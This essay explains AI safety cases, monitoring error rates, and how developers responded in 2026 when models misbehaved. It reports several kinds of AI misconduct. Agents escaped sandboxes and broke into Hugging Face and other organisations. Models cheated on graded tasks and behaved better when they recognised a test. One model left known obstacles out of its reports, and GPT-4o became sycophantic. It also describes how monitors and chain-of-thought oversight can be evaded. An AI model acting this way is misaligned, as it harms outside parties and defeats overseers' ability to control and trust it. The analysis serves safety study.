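Engineers in older hazardous industries usually make that overall argument in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and companies now write them for railways, offshore oil platforms and driverless cars. AI developers have begun to write them too. A safety case can combine proofs, test results and expert opinion, but much of the evidence about frontier models comes from tests and monitors that also make errors.

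### From claims to evidence

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- The objectives state how safe the system has to be.
- The scope states which model, users, safeguards and period the case covers.
- The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explain why the evidence supports each claim.
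- The evidence includes test results, proofs, expert judgements and records of the developer's plans.

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the test results mean that the risk is acceptable. Presenting the results alone, or listing the good practices it followed, is not enough. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. A developer that argues a model is safe because it is below the framework's capability thresholds must also justify those thresholds. This makes a safety case more demanding than a promise to follow a procedure, because a developer that followed its procedure perfectly would still have to show that the procedure works.

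In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguish four arguments a developer could make. They expect developers to need the later ones as models become more powerful.

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the model could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as filters and a sandbox.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do great harm, but it behaves as it should.
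- Deference: credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe.

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, because developers had no well-established methods for supporting the other three kinds of argument. Some models are now too capable for that. In August 2026 OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but the next month, in *Path to Astra*, it judged that the model did. OpenAI can therefore hardly argue that Astra is unable to do serious damage in cybersecurity, so it has to argue that its controls work or that the model is trustworthy.

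### A short case for one release

The company in the earlier example will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model enables a biological attack. Its safety case for releasing the model might look like this.

| Part | What the company states | Evidence | Where risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | For one year, the model runs only on the company's computers, with its filters on | Security tests and access records | Someone steals the weights and runs the model without filters |
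| Claim 1 | At most 20 serious attackers will try to use the model | Expert estimates | There may be 200 |
| Claim 2 | With the model's full help, each would have at most a 1% chance of success | Trials with novices | Real attackers may be more skilled than the volunteers |
| Claim 3 | The filters stop 99.5% of attackers | Attacks by hired experts | An attacker may find a method that the experts missed |

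The argument connects the claims by multiplying their figures. The company expects 20 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.001 successful attacks a year, which just meets the objective. This is the residual risk that the company knowingly accepts.

The last column contains more residual risk, which the 0.001 leaves out. If each of the three numbers is too optimistic by a factor of two, the company should expect 0.008 attacks a year, eight times its limit. The whole argument might also be wrong. Suppose the company is 95% sure that its claims hold, and that if they don't, the filters might as well not exist. Without filters it would expect 0.2 attacks a year, so its overall expectation is

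0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011

This is eleven times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is unsound. It is pessimistic to assume that the filters would then stop nobody, but even if they still stopped half of the attackers, the total would be about 0.006, which is still well above the limit.

Stricter objectives make this problem worse. In an illustrative objective, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the model has a probability of at least 10⁻⁷ a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. If the model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an event without safeguards, the developer would have to be about 99.99% sure that its argument about the safeguards was sound. It is hard to imagine anyone being that sure of an argument about a new AI model. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to have looser objectives that don't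 involve numbers.

Even so, the table is useful, because critics can see which number to dispute.

### The objection from safety engineers

Some specialists in safety cases think AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier safety cases mostly justify a release after the fact. The developer builds a model, tests it, finds nothing seriously wrong and concludes that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their products, for example by checking what a bird strike does to a propeller. But an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not because it passed its tests.

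In established practice, work on a safety case begins before the system is built. Engineers list the hazards, eliminate those they can, and make the rest less likely or less severe. They log each hazard and what they have done about it, and they record the risk that remains. A "risk owner", the person or organisation responsible for that risk, then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it, usually under the "reasonably practicable" rule. The engineers keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service.

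Some safeguards are available only early in development, so it matters when a developer starts its safety case. A developer worried about biological weapons could remove papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data before training starts. If it begins its safety case a week before release, it can still add filters or restrict access, but it would have to retrain the model to leave the papers out.

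Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published sketch, researchers support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two. If the evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking exercises, they would still need to explain why it could not carry out a real attack by another route.

Feakins and colleagues worry most about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision the company has already made. They see the same concern in an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. As they report it, Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. This could easily happen, since a team whose job is to argue that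 a model is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so they treat Greenblatt's objection as a criticism of how AI researchers use safety cases.

This reply works only if developers follow the full method, and the method doesn't remove the incentive. A company could keep an excellent hazard log for years and still write an argument that favours release. Buhl and colleagues mention critics who thought safety cases gave false assurance in other industries too. They also acknowledge little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

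The criticism is also a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who had already called a safety case a "living document" in 2024. They wanted developers to sketch the argument during design, use it to choose safeguards, and update it after release if, for instance, someone discovered a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion too brief. Their criticism applies better to Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment decisions.

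In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer can't remove all knowledge of weapons from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds a second kind of safety training. The risk owner then accepts that training on human feedback also makes the model more likely to flatter users. But the example doesn't include how often the model would still help someone make a weapon, which is the residual risk the owner most needs to know. A careful procedure ensures that somebody asks for this number, but the developer still has to measure it.

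### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has moved some of this work earlier, into training. In September 2026, after its agents had escaped from their restrictions more than once, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards it for doing them well. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

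OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for the documentation. It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines also leave out deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This gap is almost the opposite of the one Feakins and colleagues criticise in safety cases that cover only release.

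The documentation would have to cover three technical subjects:

- Alignment. Agents and people check the training tasks for flaws that would let the model earn a high score by cheating, and developers adjust the graders to penalise cheating.
- Containment. Developers strengthen the sandbox and the computers that host it, and have models from the training run try to break out. They store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
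- Monitoring. A live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If it raises a priority alert and nobody acknowledges it in time, the training run pauses automatically.

The most detailed account of the approval process is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team finishes its documentation, another employee writes a dissent that sets out possible flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the documentation, and any one of them can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies can read the documentation, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause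 every affected run.

The written dissent is the best answer here to Greenblatt's objection, because it gives somebody the job of finding evidence against the run. The vetoes also help, because a single doubtful leader can stop the run. But the people with vetoes all work for a company that loses money and time when a run stops. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would prefer to give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well.

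thezvi also worries about relying on lists of risks, although one of OpenAI's headings is "residual risk completeness". Even if a developer confirms that it has dealt with every risk on its list, nobody can check the list against risks that no one has thought of. He doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but he considers them far better than current practice and wants OpenAI to adopt them.

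OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases, and it has invited outsiders to test some of the claims in them. Apollo Research will place a team of six in the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. "Subversion" here means that a model secretly works against its developers. The team will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
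2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims are much easier to examine than a general claim that the model is safe. They also back each other up to some extent, since a model might pass every test and still leave signs of subversion in the records of its work. But the third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors couldn't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a lack of known attempts would be much weaker evidence. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

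OpenAI wants other developers to accept a similar burden of proof. On 30 November it proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. Such a rule would rely heavily on monitoring, which usually means having one model judge another.

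### What a fallible grader does to the numbers

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model takes unauthorised actions. It uses a second model, the grader, to read the records of 100,000 runs and flag the failures. The grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. The true failure rate, which the developer doesn't know, is 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
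| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.09% of runs, about eleven times the true failure rate. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. As with the safety filters, most flags are false because failures are rare, even though the grader judges 99% of runs correctly.

The developer can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates. The flags consist of the failures that the grader catches and the good runs that it wrongly flags, so

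flag rate = catch rate × failure rate + false-flag rate × (1 − failure rate)

Rearranging gives

failure rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct.

The correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the developer thinks the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of good runs when it really flags 1%, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.0066, or 0.66%, which is over six times the true 0.1%. An assumed false-flag rate of 1.2% gives a negative failure rate, which a careless developer might report as a model that never fails. A mistake about the catch rate matters much less. Using 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

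To estimate the failure rate to within half of its true value, with 95% confidence, the developer would have to measure the grader's false-flag rate on about 190,000 runs already known to be good. A failure rate of one in a million would require far more.

Having people check the flags usually takes less work. They would read the 1,089 flagged records, find the 90 real failures and divide by the 90% catch rate to estimate 100 failures in 100,000 runs. This method doesn't use the false-flag rate, but it depends on the catch rate, which developers often have to measure on failures they staged themselves. A model's own failures may be harder to spot. Suppose there were 300 failures and the grader caught only 30% of them. People would again find 90, divide by 90% and report 100, a third of the true number. To discover the mistake, they would have to read some of the unflagged runs. With 210 missed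 failures among nearly 99,000 unflagged runs, they would find about one in every 470 records.

OpenAI's monitoring has two stages. According to Help Net Security, classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and send anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. If an investigator had the same error rates as the grader above and made errors independently of the classifier, it would forward 81 of the 90 real failures and only about 10 of the 999 false flags. About 89% of the final alerts would then be real, but the system would miss 19 failures in 100 instead of 10. This would save staff a lot of time, but a developer using the alerts in a safety case must measure the combined error rates of both stages.

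### Models that recognise a test

Even with a perfect grader, tests would give the wrong rate of misbehaviour if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The developer will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of tests, a fifth of the real rate.

If the developer knew which tests the model had recognised, it could discard them and calculate the real rate from the rest. It could look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down. If only half of the recognised tests contain such a remark, the developer will discard 40% of the tests and calculate a rate of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.7%. This is more accurate than 0.4% but still a third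 of the real rate.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and, as 卜 explains, whether they adjust their behaviour in response. Developers should also set levels of recognition that would block the run. The rule is sensible, but developers can apply it only to the recognition they detect.

The guidelines also protect the chain of thought as evidence. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning during training, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. If graders penalised a model for writing "I could cheat here", it might learn to cheat without writing it. The developer would then lose a warning sign while its monitoring results seemed to improve. OpenAI now measures how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before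 deployment.

Buhl and colleagues expected that safety cases might eventually have to rely less on how models behave and more on an understanding of their internal workings, since a model could change its behaviour to pass a test. They also pointed out that even developers lacked this understanding. Until developers have it, clean test results are evidence that a model is trustworthy only as far as the developer can show that the model hadn't detected the test.

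### Faulty tests and disputed scores

Sometimes the fault is in the test. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests that check whether a model's code works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

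Remembering the answers makes a model seem more capable than it is, while faulty tests that reject correct code make it seem less capable, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Faulty tests are more dangerous in an inability argument. If the tests rejected a perfect programmer's solutions to all 82 flawed problems, the programmer would score about 84%. A company that used a test like this for a dangerous skill and set its capability threshold at 85% might never see a model cross it.

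OpenAI found the faults by looking closely at problems that models kept failing. Developers should do the same with tests of dangerous capabilities, rather than investigate only the alarming results, because a model's failure on those tests is what allows its release.

Testers may also disagree about what a result means even when the test and the grader work properly. In June 2026, METR published three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

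Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It completes 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30, for example by finding the answers in a file that it wasn't supposed to open. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40/70) if the tester leaves those runs out. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore below eight hours on the first method and above it on the other two. The model may have cheated mostly on tasks that it couldn't do honestly, in which case 57% is too high.

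A cautious developer should count cheating as failure when claiming that people can rely on the model to do its work, but should normally count it as success when claiming that the model is too weak to be dangerous. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly and found a quicker way. Breaking into a protected file may also demonstrate the skill that a cybersecurity threshold is supposed to detect.

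## What have developers done when failures remained or came to light?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic later halted training, held back models or did both. The companies improvised much of their response.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. In July, agents running on these models escaped the test environment, took over parts of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and login credentials. An unreleased research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

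The agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the test, though nobody had told them to. The test had 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Many agents already had an answer that would have earned full marks, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer.

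OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. Its monitors read models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in this test. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A failure rate measured on the finished product would therefore have greatly understated the danger during testing.

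Staff also missed chances to intervene. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it, incidentally wiping the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know what the other team had seen, and within days the agents had rebuilt the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warning signs.

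Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard they had already been cancelled. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI's written rules did not fit this situation well. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level. It requires them during development, regardless of deployment plans, only for a model at the "Critical" level. The research model was never meant for release, so a rule about deployment offered little protection against what it did in a test.

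OpenAI eventually published a 37-page technical report in August, alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore didn't cover the warnings in May and June, and the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of those warnings.

### Two pauses in training

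OpenAI responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026), and the company moved staff to security and alignment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models would behave well. These were sensible conditions for resuming, but OpenAI did not publish what results would satisfy them. It restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after describing it as still on hold.

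On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around a block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October, after an investigation and security upgrades, with the models cut off from the live internet.

Monitoring had improved. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model caught the September escape, whereas in July the monitors had not been running. But the barrier had failed again. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI concedes that even several layers of isolation cannot guarantee that a more capable model won't get through.

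The company now enforces part of its response through software. Its Control Room system gives each research job an identification number and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case. A researcher in a hurry would find this harder to ignore than a written policy, but the approved safety case could still be wrong.

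### The model OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers.

Shelving GPT-6.1 was the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to the response that companies promise in their frameworks, which is to withhold a model when its test results are unacceptable. OpenAI later said it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

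OpenAI's frameworks set no maximum rate of unauthorised actions, so outsiders can't easily check by how much 6.1 fell short or 6.2 passed. The newer model also tends to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which makes other failures harder to notice.

Exame also cites an Axios report, based on accounts from more than two dozen people, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic find some unreleased models harder to control than earlier ones. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories. That would prevent misuse by customers, but the July break-in involved a model that no customer could use.

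### What the other companies found

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to look for similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three unnamed organisations. If each break-in happened in a single run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, and a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding one.

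On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause targeted the activities most like those that had gone wrong, and the rest of its development continued.

KTVU also lists disclosures by Meta and Google. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test by Irregular, a security startup, after a configuration mistake gave the model internet access. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, about four months earlier, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. A framework that relies on companies to learn from each other's accidents works badly with delays like that, because other developers could have checked their own test environments in the meantime.

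ITPro mentions a hacked Australian government website among the year's other admissions. In another case, AI agents run by an unidentified party tried to break into a Canadian government site. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found that their methods resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Outsiders can therefore sometimes detect an agent's activity without being able to establish who was running it.

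The break-ins at all four companies happened during evaluations, which are the frameworks' main means of detecting danger. Testers have good reason to remove a model's safeguards and give it difficult targets when they want to find the limits of its abilities, but both make an escape more dangerous. Testing is still justified, because discovering the same abilities after release would be worse. But a framework's estimate of residual risk has to include the risk from the tests themselves.

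### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's largest delay, which put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He adds that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the decision.

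The delay will last longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes what the company is doing with the time:

- It is moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, while smaller-scale research and development continues.
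- It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computers for its most sensitive model weights.
- It is holding back some frontier models from general release until its systems for preventing misuse improve.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait gives staff time to notice a fault before it can affect the next model, though two weeks is short for finding a rare fault.

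Anthropic's written policy does not seem to have required the delay. The policy requires a delay only if, among other conditions, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close or strong evidence that every close competitor can contain the risk. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is doubtful that Anthropic had strong evidence about all its rivals' safeguards. To its credit, Anthropic appears to have done more than it had promised, but a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

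The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is much less impressed. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. In a filing on 26 October, before its shares began trading, the company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month". It also kept selling new models, including two released on 9 November.

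These points about verification are fair, but they are weaker as evidence that the delay is meaningless. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. A company can also reasonably sell a model it has tested while it postpones one whose abilities it can't yet know. Anthropic has forgone revenue before. Tech Trenches reports Amodei saying that the company held back Mythos from February to June and lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

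### Errors that companies ship anyway

Developers handle hallucination very differently from actions a model takes without permission. They release the model, publish an error rate, warn users to check important answers and try to reduce hallucination in the next version. OpenAI released its October update to GPT-6 Luna even though the update made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier. Less than a month before that release, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models because one of them contacted a chatbot without permission.

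The difference is partly defensible, because most false statements do limited damage if users check them, while an escaped model may do something irreversible. But the people who most need a medical or legal answer are often the least able to check it.

A company may withdraw a model because of an ordinary fault in its behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April.

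That month and the next, OpenAI explained why it had released the update. The standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions. One probable cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often like being agreed with.

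The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the old version and could switch everyone back to it. This could stop the harm from growing, though it could not undo advice people had already followed. A rollback would help much less with leaked weapons advice or stolen weights.

OpenAI also promised afterwards to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even without a precise measurement. This goes further than its frontier frameworks, which do not cover hallucination. The Luna update does not necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI did not commit to withholding less accurate models. It could have considered the extra errors and judged them tolerable.

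### Refusing a use because the model is unreliable

In a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic cited unreliability as a reason for refusing to support fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said in a statement on 26 February 2026 that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", by which he meant weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved in the decision. He also refused to support mass surveillance of Americans, but on different grounds.

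Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be necessary for national defence. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. The refusal was therefore conditional, although he gave no failure rate at which Anthropic would reverse it.

Remedies that work elsewhere are hard to apply to weapons. A model that identifies targets correctly 99.9% of the time would make about 20 mistakes in 20,000 decisions during a war, and nobody can undo an attack on a civilian vehicle. The model could hold fire, but people may also die if the vehicle is hostile. An enemy would also look for ways to make the model fail, so its accuracy might soon fall below the 99.9% measured on a test range.

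The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Officials said they had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but they would not let a company set the limits of lawful military operations. There is a decent argument for the Pentagon's position. Elected governments answer for how wars are fought, armed forces have their own procedures for testing weapons, and a supplier that can veto one use may later try to veto others. Soldiers also misidentify targets, so a model could make some errors and still be an improvement.

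But the developer knows things about its model that the buyer may not, including how it fails. An aircraft manufacturer that tells an air force not to fly above a certain speed is giving safety information, even if the air force finds it inconvenient. The main question is whether Anthropic was describing a limit of its product or making policy on behalf of the government, and it was doing some of both.

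After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March 2026, and the early rulings were mixed. Even so, Anthropic later joined other companies in signing an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That agreement does not settle who decides whether a model is reliable enough to choose a target.

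### A scale for failures that companies expect

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. The software industry has long rated security flaws in a similar way. By publishing the draft, the forum in effect admitted that safeguards will keep failing, since such a scale is useful only if companies expect to keep finding flaws.

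Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than tools already available | About as capable as a model with no safeguards |
| Scope | Works for one particular action or target | Works across unrelated kinds of cyber attack without a redesign |
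| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it. A widely known jailbreak that is very easy to use would therefore be rated as minor if it only let the model do what other tools already do. Because capability gain is measured against those tools, the same jailbreak could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026 as they improve, even if it does just as much damage.

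The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Anthropic had proposed a very similar scale in July, after an incident that made Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. A common scale could help companies decide which flaws to fix first and discuss them using a shared definition of "serious", but someone would still have to decide which rating warrants taking a model offline.

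### Which responses followed written rules?

The companies' rules influenced some of these decisions, but they rarely determined them.

| Response | Basis in a written rule | What the company decided for itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stronger controls on Astra in August | Strong: a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development | Whether Astra might be Critical, and which controls were enough |
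| OpenAI's August and September pauses | Weak: no published rule set their scope or length | What to stop, and when to resume |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Partial: OpenAI cited its safety criteria | How much unauthorised behaviour was too much |
| Anthropic's partial pause and six-week delay | Weak: the policy requires a delay only in narrow conditions | The standard, the length and the exceptions |
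| The GPT-4o rollback | None specific to sycophancy | Everything, with a rule about behaviour afterwards |
| Refusing autonomous weapons | Terms of use and contracts, outside the safety framework | How reliable a model would have to be |

Developers often did better by improvising than they would have by just following their rules. A company that did only what its framework required might have continued training in September, and Anthropic could have started its next model on time. Companies also wrote new rules after most of the failures. OpenAI's July break-in, for example, led to clearer instructions on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

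Nobody can rely on an improvised response in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI says that its pause was costly and that it had to decide without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. A company in that position has a reason to make its next pause shorter, and no published rule would prevent it from doing so.

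## What do laws, regulators and courts require when errors remain?

None of the main laws on AI requires a model to be free of errors. The European Union's rules mostly require the remaining risk to be acceptable, and American state laws mostly require developers to disclose how they manage it. A company can't drop these duties as it could a voluntary promise, unless a legislature changes the law. Courts look at individual false statements and ask whether the company took reasonable care, whether anyone believed the statement and what harm it did them.

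### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, as Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. It prohibits some uses, tightly regulates "high-risk" ones, requires transparency for others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, for example, but answering a student's questions about history is not.

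The main rule on residual risk is in *Article 9* of the EU AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them "in as far as technically feasible" through design. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The final version is less strict and covers only risks that better design or better information for users could reasonably reduce.

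Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable", so the provider judges first what is acceptable. But it requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppose a company decides before testing that its hiring tool may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. If the tool rejects 35 out of 1,000 qualified applicants (3.5%), it fails, and the company can't then raise the limit to 4%. But the company could have chosen 5% at the start, and a regulator would then have to argue that 5% was inappropriate for hiring.

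The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and providers to declare that level in the instructions for use. An employer who reads that a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants, for example, can have a person review the rejections. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for instance by having a backup.

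These two articles are the closest the Act comes to regulating ordinary model errors, and neither applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An online edition of *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

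### The code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable, which it describes as having "systemic risk". Developers can show that they meet the extra duties by following the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), though following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

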